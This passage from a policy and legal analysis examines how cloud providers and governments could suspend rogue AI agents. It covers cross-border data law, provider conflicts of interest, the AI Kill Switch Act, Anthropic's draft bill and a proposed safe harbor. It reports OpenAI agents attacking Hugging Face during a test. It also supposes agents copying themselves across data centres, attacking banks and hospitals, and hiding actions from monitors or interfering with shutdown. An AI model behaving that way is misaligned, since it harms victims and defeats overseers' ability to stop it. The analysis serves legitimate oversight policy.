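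The EU has given investigators powers much like those in the CLOUD Act. Under its e-Evidence rules, which apply from August 2026, authorities in one member state can demand data directly from a provider's office or representative in another, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply, but only eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. It can object that the order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU, and a court then weighs the order against that law. American companies may need this procedure, because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids them from giving foreign governments the contents of messages without a CLOUD Act agreement.

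China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's approval. The law has no comity test, no exception for emergencies, and no deadline for a decision. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose their business licenses. If an agent copied itself to a data center in China, the operator could still pause it, because the rule only restricts handing over data. But investigators in other countries might wait a long time for the logs showing where the agent went next.

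### A workload under two orders

Suppose an American cloud company has a German subsidiary with a data center in Frankfurt. A German customer runs an AI agent there that schedules medicine deliveries to hospitals. The US government concludes that the agent is also breaking into American banks and orders the parent company to halt the workload and send the FBI a copy. The customer denies the accusation and gets a German court injunction requiring the subsidiary to keep the workload running.

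The CLOUD Act covers only data, so the US government needs another legal basis to order the halt. It could sanction the customer or send a letter like the one Anthropic received. Many US sanctions do not directly bind foreign subsidiaries, but they forbid the parent company from helping a subsidiary do prohibited business. A subsidiary that depends on its parent's engineers and software might therefore be legally free to continue but unable to do so.

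The EU's blocking statute would apply only if the EU had listed the American law in question. The injunction matters more, because a German court can impose fines of up to €250,000 for each violation and jail the responsible managers. The fine is small for a large cloud company, so the parent would probably fear American prosecutors more. But the managers in Frankfurt may have to carry out the shutdown, and they could be jailed for it.

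Different rules apply to the copy. A CLOUD Act warrant covers the agent's disk if the parent can obtain its contents, and the parent could rely only on the older comity test. If the disk holds patients' names, the warrant alone would not make the transfer lawful under Article 48. The FBI could ask the German authorities for the data under a treaty, but this often takes months. A European investigator might get it much faster. If the agent had also attacked a hospital in France and put patients in danger, French authorities could use the e-Evidence rules to require the subsidiary to hand over the data within eight hours.

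The table shows how the subsidiary's options would fit the two sides' demands.

| Step | American orders | German injunction | EU data rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent alone | Violates both | Complies | No conflict |
| Block its traffic to the banks | Stops the attack but is not a full halt | Probably complies, depending on the wording | No conflict |
| Copy the disk and keep the copy in Germany | Preserves the evidence but does not disclose it | Complies | Probably lawful |
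| Send the copy to the FBI | Meets the demand for data | Complies | May violate the GDPR or the Data Act |
| Halt the workload | Meets the demand for a halt | Violates it | No conflict |

The company's best choice is to block the traffic to the banks at once, copy the disk and keep the copy in Frankfurt. It could then show the German judge its evidence, which the judge may not have seen before granting the injunction, and ask an American court for more time. The hospitals would keep getting their medicine during the legal proceedings.

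This compromise works only if the company can separate the attack from the deliveries. That would be difficult if the agent reached the banks through the same outside service it used to contact the hospitals. The company would then have to choose which order to disobey, and it would be tempted to obey whichever government could punish it more. A government's power to punish the company may have little to do with how dangerous the agent is.

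### What cloud companies can promise

Disputes like these have made European customers nervous about American clouds. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) discusses how the International Criminal Court (ICC) is handling the need to move away from American technology. The British government objects to the sanctions on the court but, according to UK Parliament's *International Criminal Court* (2026), was still assessing in October 2026 what support to offer the people affected.

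Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight any government order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, and to arrange for customers to keep operating if it began to lose, according to *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders* (Chan, 2025). Its plans included a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centers and a backup of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use. Milward told MPs that Microsoft could offer Britain a similar arrangement and would defend its government customers in US courts. Charlie Maynard MP replied that the US government would always have more power over Microsoft than anyone else.

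A promise to sue is most useful when an order leaves time for a lawsuit. A company usually has to obey while it sues unless a judge suspends the order, and Anthropic had only hours. A European board could refuse to carry out an American order, but the parent company can usually replace the board. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

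Sovereign clouds, which keep data and operations under local control, offer more protection, but how much depends on who owns them. In January 2026 Amazon opened a European cloud in Germany with its own management and staff in the EU. Amazon still owns it, so an American court could decide that Amazon controls the cloud's data. Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software in its own data centers. The US government would have a much weaker claim to Bleu's data, but it could forbid Microsoft to supply updates. Bleu's cloud would then keep running for a time but gradually become less secure.

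Holding their own encryption keys helps customers keep data private but does not prevent a shutdown. For customers who fear a shutdown, Microsoft sells Azure Local, which runs on their own premises and can work for a period without a connection to Microsoft.

The same protections would also hinder a justified cutoff. Microsoft could not remotely pause a rogue agent on a disconnected Azure Local system, so someone on the premises would have to do it. Amazon's European cloud has its own staff, so an emergency contact in Seattle might have no authority to stop machines in Germany and would need to know whom to call there.

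## Whether private firms should make emergency decisions

When governments disagree or take too long, the decision falls to the company whose machines are running the agent. That company is unelected and may have money at stake whichever way it decides. Many scholars and campaigners think infrastructure providers already have too much power over their customers, but most of them are writing about speech, which is a different kind of problem from an agent breaking into hospital computer systems.

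### The case for acting first

The best argument for private action is that providers control the equipment. Their engineers have to carry out a cutoff even when a government orders it, so the only question is whether they may act without an order. Leaving the agent running is also a decision, and the people the agent harms usually have no contract with the provider.

Speed only partly supports letting private firms make emergency decisions. A provider can block a machine's traffic within minutes, while Microsoft's fastest court orders took a day. But OpenAI needed five and a half hours to start shutting down its own tests in July 2026, and Cloudflare took 12 days to block Kiwi Farms. Governments can also act quickly, as with the 90-minute deadline for Anthropic.

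Providers' technical knowledge is also limited. A cloud company can find and isolate an account's machines but usually can't tell which model they are running. Its ability to isolate the machines is a good reason to let it choose how to intervene, but the developer or the victim may be a better judge of the danger.

Providers don't need to wait for a new statute, because most of their contracts already let them suspend a customer. But while the customer agreed to those terms, others affected by the decision, such as a hospital under attack or the customer's own users, had no say in them.

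The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give providers a further reason to act, though they are not binding law. Under the principles, a company should try to prevent or reduce harm to people's rights that is directly linked to its services, even if it did not contribute to the harm. If it can't address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. An agent disabling a hospital's equipment would be among the first to address. But the company should also consider the harm it would do by ending a business relationship, and offer a complaints process to the people it affects.

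In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended online services' freedom to set their own rules, describes dozens of responses short of removing a user or a post. An engineer with that flexibility, who can block one connection instead of suspending a whole account, will often do less damage than an official with a single all-purpose order.

### Power without a hearing

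*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes a system in which governments and companies both regulate speakers, and governments press the companies to do more. When a company takes down someone's speech, the speaker gets no notice or hearing, and the company acts as "prosecutor, judge, jury, and executioner". Klonick's *The New Governors* found that the big social media platforms have built detailed rules and trained staff to apply them, much like a legal system, but have little direct accountability to their users.

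Balkin accepts that social networks have to make decisions about content, but he thinks domain name companies, hosts such as AWS, and protection services such as Cloudflare generally should not. Unpopular speakers depend on these services, a cutoff removes innocent material along with the rest, and outsiders can't see how the company decided. He would, however, allow payment companies to refuse customers engaged in illegal business. Extending this exception to cloud companies would cover most attacks by AI agents.

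The lack of a prior hearing matters less if the customer gets one soon afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let city officials seize and destroy food they believed was rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue later. The decision applies only to governments, but its reasoning also fits private companies. A customer suspended without a hearing has little reason to complain if the suspension lasts a few hours, but a very good reason if it lasts for months.

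It is harder to say what gives a company the authority to make a customer lose money to protect a hospital. The provider has the strongest case for acting when the agent is doing something legislators have already made a crime, such as breaking into computers, because the provider is then enforcing a public rule on its own property. If it decides by itself that a lawful model is too dangerous to run, it is also making the rule.

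Mistakes can also hurt people who never dealt with the provider, such as the users of the apps that went offline when Google suspended Railway. These users had no warning and nobody at Google to appeal to.

### Pressure out of public view

A government can still ask for a cutoff that it can't lawfully order. Balkin argues that once companies have built the means to block people, governments will try to use it. In one of his examples, the US government pressed payment companies to drop WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents. Yet Balkin thinks WikiLeaks was in much the same legal position as a newspaper, which could not have been prosecuted for publishing the same material.

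AWS stopped hosting WikiLeaks on December 1, 2010, a day after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted the company about the site. AWS said it acted because WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, not because of the government's inquiry, but outsiders had no way to check this.

American law gives some protection to a customer suspended under government pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. But the customer has to prove that the pressure led to the suspension. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, people whose social media posts had been restricted lost because they could not tie the restrictions closely enough to pressure from officials. A cloud customer would have the same trouble if an official had phoned its provider privately. If the customer's machine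 was attacking other networks, the customer might have no free-speech claim, and informal pressure would then face even less legal restraint than it does in disputes about speech.

Companies find it easier to refuse a public request. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine openly asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain, and ICANN publicly declined because this was not its role. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in *Wartime Is a Bad Time To Mess With the Internet* (2022) that interfering with internet infrastructure for political or military reasons was likely to backfire.

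### Investor, supplier and competitor

The largest cloud companies own stakes in the leading AI developers, rent them computers, sell their models and compete with them. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In return for their investments, the cloud companies received equity and, to varying degrees, consultation rights, exclusive terms and a share of revenue. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

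These ties have grown since then. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through cloud companies' marketplaces. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from NVIDIA. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon now owns about 5% of OpenAI.

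| Provider | Interest in Anthropic | Interest in OpenAI | Develops its own models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, projected after Anthropic's stock market listing | About 5% | Yes |
| Google | 13.7%, projected after the listing | None reported | Yes |
| Microsoft | Investor | About 27% in October 2025, before later investors joined | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Investor | $30 billion investment | Yes |

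The Anthropic percentages could change. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* a 12% cap on Amazon's stake a few weeks before the projection. These shares generally carry no votes, so Amazon and Google can't use them to run Anthropic, but both companies still gain or lose money depending on how well Anthropic does.

The earlier formula for when a provider will act shows how much this could matter. Let *g* be what the provider gains from the suspension itself, whether or not the agent is dangerous, with a negative *g* for a loss. The provider now acts when

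*p* > (*c* − *g*) / (*c* + *h*).

In the earlier example, where *h* was $1 million and *c* was $2 million, the provider's threshold was 67%. The provider's financial interests can change this threshold even when the evidence about the agent stays the same. If the customer is a competitor and the suspension would bring the provider $1 million of new business, the threshold drops to 33%. If the provider owns part of the customer and would lose an extra $1 million from the suspension, the threshold rises to 100%, so the provider never acts.

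Real stakes are far larger. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. At that value, a 14.7% stake would be worth about $142 billion, and a suspension that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost Amazon about $1.4 billion.

An investor would also lose money if the agent went on to cause a disaster, which raises *h*. Amazon therefore has good reason to want a real attack stopped, but also reason to want it stopped quietly. A private phone call to Anthropic might well be the fastest way to stop it, but would leave other providers and victims without a warning.

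Google, however, could have a financial incentive to suspend Anthropic's service. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Google did so and then suspended the service long enough for Anthropic to miss a target, Google might be able to keep some of that money.

An emergency could also give a cloud company a reason to inspect a competitor's work. The FTC's staff noted that partnerships with AI developers already give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information, which they might use to develop their own models. A disk copied during an emergency could hold much more, including the model itself. It would make sense for the provider to let only its incident responders open the copy, and not staff who build its own AI.

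Providers sometimes raise concerns despite a conflict of interest. Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about Anthropic's models in June 2026, a source told Reuters, even though Amazon had invested in the company. But since Amazon also competes with Anthropic, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the warning was about safety.

### Does the argument about speech apply to machines?

In December 2022, EFF and a coalition of 56 organizations, including ARTICLE 19, called on infrastructure companies not to police content, with "rare exceptions" that they did not define. Their statement, Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, gives eight reasons, some of which are much weaker when the target is a running program.

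The coalition's first reason is that infrastructure companies can't act precisely. It says AWS can deny service only to a whole site or account. The objection is fair if the problem is one post on a customer's website, but if the problem is a single machine or key, AWS can isolate the machine or revoke the key. The objection still applies to a registrar, which can't suspend part of a domain name.

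The coalition also expects infrastructure companies to misjudge the speech of marginalized groups. Attack traffic is easier to judge than a joke or a political slogan, because thousands of logins with stolen passwords mean much the same thing in any culture. Security researchers would probably be most at risk of being misjudged, because their authorized tests look like attacks to outsiders.

The coalition also warns that if companies build a way to cut people off, governments and private interests will try to take it over. That warning applies fully here. A system that can pause any machine within a minute can also pause a newspaper's server, and a government could claim that the newspaper was running a rogue agent. The provider should therefore insist on evidence about what the machine is doing, whoever makes the request.

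The coalition worries that a customer who loses service may have nowhere else to go, and Balkin wants stronger competition policy so that a few companies don't control public debate. Having more cloud companies would make a wrongful suspension less damaging, but it would also give an escaped agent more places to rent a machine.

One way to separate speech from machine activity is to ask whether the harm would happen if nobody read what the system produced. An agent that encrypts a hospital's files does the same damage either way. A model that publishes propaganda does harm only if people read it, so the arguments against policing speech apply to it as they would to a human author. Phishing emails and instructions for making a pathogen are harder cases, because they also do harm only through a reader but can still be criminal or lead to deaths. A provider should get outside expert advice before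 stopping a system for what it tells people about biology, since the provider's engineers are unlikely to know whether the information is dangerous.

The distinction may also determine how far lawmakers can regulate these cutoffs. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choice of which posts to show as the company's own expression. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) expects digital companies to use free-speech rights to resist regulation, including rules meant to protect their users. A cloud company that pauses a virtual machine would have a weak free-speech objection to a law that made it explain the decision or hear an appeal, because it is not editing anything.

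### Six tests for a cutoff

The objections suggest six tests of whether a private cutoff is legitimate. None of them requires a provider to wait before acting.

The first question is whether the provider had published its criteria. Rules written in advance make it harder for an executive to invent a reason under pressure. They are easiest to defend when they describe conduct, such as unauthorized access to other people's systems.

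The second is whether the cutoff had a stated time limit. Facebook suspended President Trump indefinitely in January 2021. In May, the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its decisions, upheld the suspension but criticized the company for imposing a penalty with no end date and no clear standard. Facebook then set a term of two years. In an AI emergency, the provider should have to decide again on current evidence when the time limit expires. The machine should not restart automatically, because an adversarial agent could wait out the limit.

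The third test is whether the customer received specific reasons. These should include any government request and any financial interest the provider has in the customer or its competitors. The fourth is whether the customer could appeal promptly to someone who had not made the decision. For an offline business, "promptly" means within hours. Other people who lost service should be able to use the same process, as the UN principles suggest.

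The fifth is whether someone independent of the provider reviewed the decision afterwards, and the sixth is whether the public can find out what happened. The provider may need to delay publication or leave out details that would help an attacker. Over time, a public record would show how often each provider is wrong and how often officials ask for cutoffs.

AWS's suspension of Parler in January 2021 is a useful case to try these on, because the lawsuit made so much of it public.

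| Test | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | AWS's rules were public, but any breach was enough for suspension | Pass |
| Time limit | AWS set no end date | Fail |
| Reasons | AWS wrote to Parler and mentioned 98 posts it had already reported | Pass |
| Prompt appeal | AWS offered no independent appeal; a judge ruled ten days after Parler sued | Fail |
| Independent review | The judge decided only whether to restore service during the case | Partial |
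| Public record | The letter leaked and the evidence came out in court, but AWS published no full account | Partial |

AWS did best on the tests that protect the provider in a contract dispute, and worst on those that would have helped Parler get back online. It could have suspended Parler that night, set a date to reconsider and listed the moderation changes it wanted by then. The suspension may have been justified despite these failures. Parler admitted that it had fallen behind on moderation, and an independent reviewer could well have agreed with AWS.

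The tests would be harder to meet in a case involving an AI agent. A judge could read Parler's posts, but a cloud company's evidence may consist of traffic logs and a copy of a machine's memory, which few outsiders can interpret and which may contain the customer's secrets. A reviewer would need technical skill, permission to see confidential material and no financial ties to the companies involved. Because the largest providers invest in so many AI developers, a search for such reviewers that began during an emergency might not finish before the emergency ended.

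## Proposals for emergency-suspension duties and safe harbors

Legislators could decide in advance when a provider should stop a dangerous workload and who pays if it stops the wrong one. So far they have mostly written rules for AI developers. The few proposals that cover infrastructure providers would require them to check their customers or maintain a way to shut customers off, but would not protect them from liability for shutting one off by mistake.

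### Duties for cloud companies

Heim and colleagues made the broadest proposal in 2024. They argued that compute providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, check what their largest customers were doing and enforce the rules. Enforcement could mean refusing to run an unlicensed model, slowing a suspicious workload while someone investigates, or disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider could act on a regulator's decision or under its own terms of service.

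The proposal is meant as a starting point for debate. A legislature would still have to decide how much evidence a provider needs, how fast it must act and who pays for mistakes. The proposal also built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, in August 2024, but it did not become law. Most of the bill concerned developers, though one section covered operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The operator would also have had to record the customer's identity and means of payment and assess whether the customer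 planned to train such a model. Fines could have reached $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for a group of related violations.

The duty would not have covered most escaped agents. It applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and to customers with enough computing power for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million. Even the smallest such cluster could finish that run in about 12 days at its theoretical top speed, and an agent running on one eight-chip server uses far less computing power.

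SB 1047 also did not specify when cluster operators should use the switch. It would have required developers, but not operators, to describe the conditions for a full shutdown in their safety plans and to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill preserved existing legal remedies, so a customer could still have sued over a mistaken shutdown. The switch would have made a cutoff faster once a provider decided on it, but a provider that feared a lawsuit would still have hesitated.

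California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the state's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers.

In January 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers. Providers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rules would also have let the department restrict certain foreigners' access to American clouds.

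ITIF, a technology policy think tank, sets out the main objections to verifying foreign customers' identities in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, and it would have to examine identity documents from around the world by hand. The criminals the government most wants to find would use stolen identities or buy verified accounts. Law-abiding foreigners might switch to non-US clouds to keep their information private.

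The objection about criminals is convincing for malicious customers, but less so for a customer who has lost control of an agent. That customer has no reason to lie, and a verified phone number might be all the provider needs. Even so, the rule would have done little to speed up a cutoff. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the reports on AI training lost their legal basis. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order, but the department has apparently never issued a final rule.

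### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), gives two reasons for the bill: that attack and the government's "awkward" use of an export law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

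The bill covers any company that operates a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

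A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
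- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second of these requires harm. This lets officials act early, but a customer-service agent that hid one trivial action from a monitor would also qualify. Misuse fits less well, because a model that helps a terrorist may be doing what its user intended.

The exception for testing is a more serious problem. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the attack was not a covered incident. Officials would reply that Hugging Face's systems were not part of the test. The bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". Congress could fix this by stating that the exception ends when a system reaches computers whose owners have not agreed to the test.

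If the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model and its records, and tell users about the order where practicable. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

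Violating these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks of revenue from the system. The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown order, and only the company that received the order can use its appeal procedure, not customers who lose service.

The bill's definition does not require a company to have trained the model, although the sponsors describe the bill as a duty for developers. A cloud company that runs another developer's model on its own machines and sells access to it meets the first two conditions, and the bill covers it if it earns enough from those sales. Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, would probably qualify. A reseller just above $500 million in sales might argue that only its commission counts as revenue.

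The bill probably doesn't cover a cloud company that only rents out machines, since its customer operates the model. Even a covered cloud company would only need an off switch for the AI systems it offers, not for a model a customer installs on a rented machine. Modal and the storage service that OpenAI's agents used would almost certainly not have been covered. Homeland Security could widen the definitions later, because the bill requires it to update them every year.

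The bill does not give companies immunity from customers' claims. A company that obeyed an order could argue that the law prevented it from keeping its contract. If it cut off a customer before receiving an order, it could rely only on its contract and existing statutes.

### Anthropic's draft and California's new plan

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous AI deployments. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and many safety advocates thought the bill would make blocking a model too difficult. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than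 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to block the model, and the court could suspend it for an initial 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. One critic he quotes points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

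Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce, which would then have to prepare its case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about four and a half days, so a court might not have ruled until the attack was ending. The damage was probably also too small to qualify. The draft bars other officials from suspending a model. None of these accounts describes a duty or protection for cloud companies, though a provider could presumably still suspend a customer under its contract.

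Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed the draft and defended the role of the courts. He wrote that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's statement and replies that officials need to take a model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

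The Fable 5 directive supports both arguments. The government acted within hours, but users lost the model for more than 18 days on weak evidence. A short suspension that ends unless a judge extends it would combine the speed Mowshowitz wants with the court review Cimino wants. Cimino compares the draft to emergency powers over workplace safety, and Mowshowitz notes that a judge can issue that kind of order without first notifying the employer.

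California returned to the subject in November 2026, when Newsom released recommendations from a panel of experts. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the plan would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the mechanism as several layers of intervention instead of a single switch. The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to pursue it.

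### What is law and what is not

So far, governments have mainly asked AI companies to plan for emergencies and report them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several of these rules. SB 53 requires large developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. China's nonbinding 2025 guidelines for generative AI services recommend constant monitoring and a swift response to emergencies.

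| Proposal or law | Who must act | Trigger | Speed | Protection from customers' claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing Through the Cloud* | Compute providers | Broken rules or dangerous behavior | Not fixed | Not fixed | Idea |
| SB 1047's cluster duty | Operators of very large clusters | None stated | Able to shut down "promptly" | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Cloud know-your-customer rule | American clouds | A foreign customer, or a decision by Commerce | No emergency deadline | None | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finished |
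| AI Kill Switch Act | Large firms offering large models | A covered incident, then an order | Set by each order | None | Pending in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce and a court | Imminent mass harm | As fast as the court rules | None reported | Draft, under revision |
| California's 2026 plan | State officials and AI companies | Officials consider a system dangerous | Immediate shutdown; reports in 24 or 48 hours | None reported | Recommendation |
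| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developers | A safety incident | Reports in 24 hours to 15 days | None for cutoffs | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act signed, takes effect in January 2027 |

The AI Kill Switch Act will expire if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on January 3, 2027. In September 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) was still discussing what would happen if the bill became law. The same deadline applies to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that would require licensed outside evaluators for leading AI models. According to Hashim, both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws such as SB 53, so a federal law could limit what California does next.

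### How the law protects banks

American banks must report suspected money laundering and fraud to the Treasury Department. The Bank Secrecy Act protects them from lawsuits, including claims "under any contract", for making the report or not telling the customer about it. Courts disagree about whether a bank also has to show that it acted in good faith.

The legal protection for banks that report suspicious activity is a popular model for cloud companies, which ITIF complains have no equivalent. But it covers telling the government about a customer, not freezing the customer's account. If it were copied word for word, a cloud company would be protected when it called the FBI but could still be liable for cutting the customer off. Banks also generally have 30 days to file a report, although they must phone the authorities about urgent cases.

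ITIF also doubts the comparison with banks because a bank can see the transactions it reports, while a cloud company usually can't see what its customers' programs are doing. It adds that banks send information one way, but stopping a cyberattack requires a continuous exchange with the government. These are good reasons not to require cloud companies to report every unusual workload, but they matter less in an emergency, when the provider has usually seen attack traffic or heard from a victim.

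Banks also show what can happen when firms are protected for reporting and risk penalties for failing to report. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could examine closely. Unnecessary reports do little harm to innocent customers, but cutting off service unnecessarily can close a business for a night.

British law comes closer to an emergency suspension. A bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent and hold the payment while it waits. If the agency doesn't respond within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If the agency refuses, the bank normally has to wait up to 31 more days, though a court can extend this period. For suspicion, the courts require only a "more than fanciful" possibility that the money is criminal.

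In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million in losses after the bank delayed several payments. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that HSBC might have to prove it had really been suspicious. HSBC proved this in 2012 and won. Parliament later protected banks from civil claims over disclosures made in good faith.

The British system lets a private company hold a payment on a low level of suspicion, but the payment can go ahead unless a public agency backs the hold within seven working days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the customer stays cut off if officials do not respond. The British default is better for innocent customers and would suit cutoffs that providers start themselves, but seven working days is too long for a business that is offline.

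### Building a safe harbor

A safe harbor for AI emergencies could combine the British deadline with the American protection from contract claims. The times and amounts below are suggestions.

| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The workload appears to be breaking into other people's systems, endangering lives or running outside its operator's control |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable suspicion for blocking traffic or pausing a machine; reasonable belief for suspending an account |
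| Permitted cuts | The narrowest cut likely to work; never deletion |
| Time limit | 72 hours, unless a court or agency extends it |
| Notice | To a public agency at once; to the customer at once, or within 24 hours if a warning would help an attacker |
| Evidence | Written reasons, plus any logs, memory and disks the provider can save |
| Review | A person who can reverse the cut answers within an hour; an independent reviewer rules within 72 hours |
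| Compensation | The provider pays a small share of an innocent customer's loss and a public fund pays most of the rest |

The trigger depends on what a workload is doing rather than how powerful the model is. Thresholds based on training costs make little sense here, because a small program using a stolen key can attack a hospital. The trigger also excludes propaganda and other offensive speech, so the safe harbor would not give providers general permission to drop unpopular customers.

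The standard of belief should be lower for smaller service cuts. A judge might read "reasonable belief" to mean that an attack was more likely than not. That would be far too demanding for a traffic block that costs an innocent customer $100,000 and might prevent $1 billion of harm. "Reasonable suspicion" allows a provider to act on a modest probability, but still requires the provider to have facts it can show to someone else.

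The legal protection should end after 72 hours, but the machine should not restart automatically. A provider with a contractual right to suspend could continue the suspension at its own risk. A provider without that right, such as CoreWeave in its contract with OpenAI, would have three days to get a court order. Microsoft has obtained court orders in one day, so three days should be enough for a strong case.

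The safe harbor has to override contracts, or it would not help CoreWeave. It should also bar customers from requiring providers to waive it, since the largest AI developers would probably demand a waiver. SB 1047 had a comparable rule voiding contract terms that waived or shifted liability for violations of the bill.

A provider that competes with the customer or owns part of it should have to disclose that interest to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the emergency was a pretext, the provider should lose all protection.

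Congress could create a safe harbor by amending the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which permits defensive measures but gives no immunity for them. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that one section of a draft federal AI law would renew and update that act. Adding defensive measures to the act's list of protected activities would take only a few words. But Congress would also have to change the act's ban on disabling other people's systems and its clause preserving contracts, and the act would still cover only cybersecurity threats.

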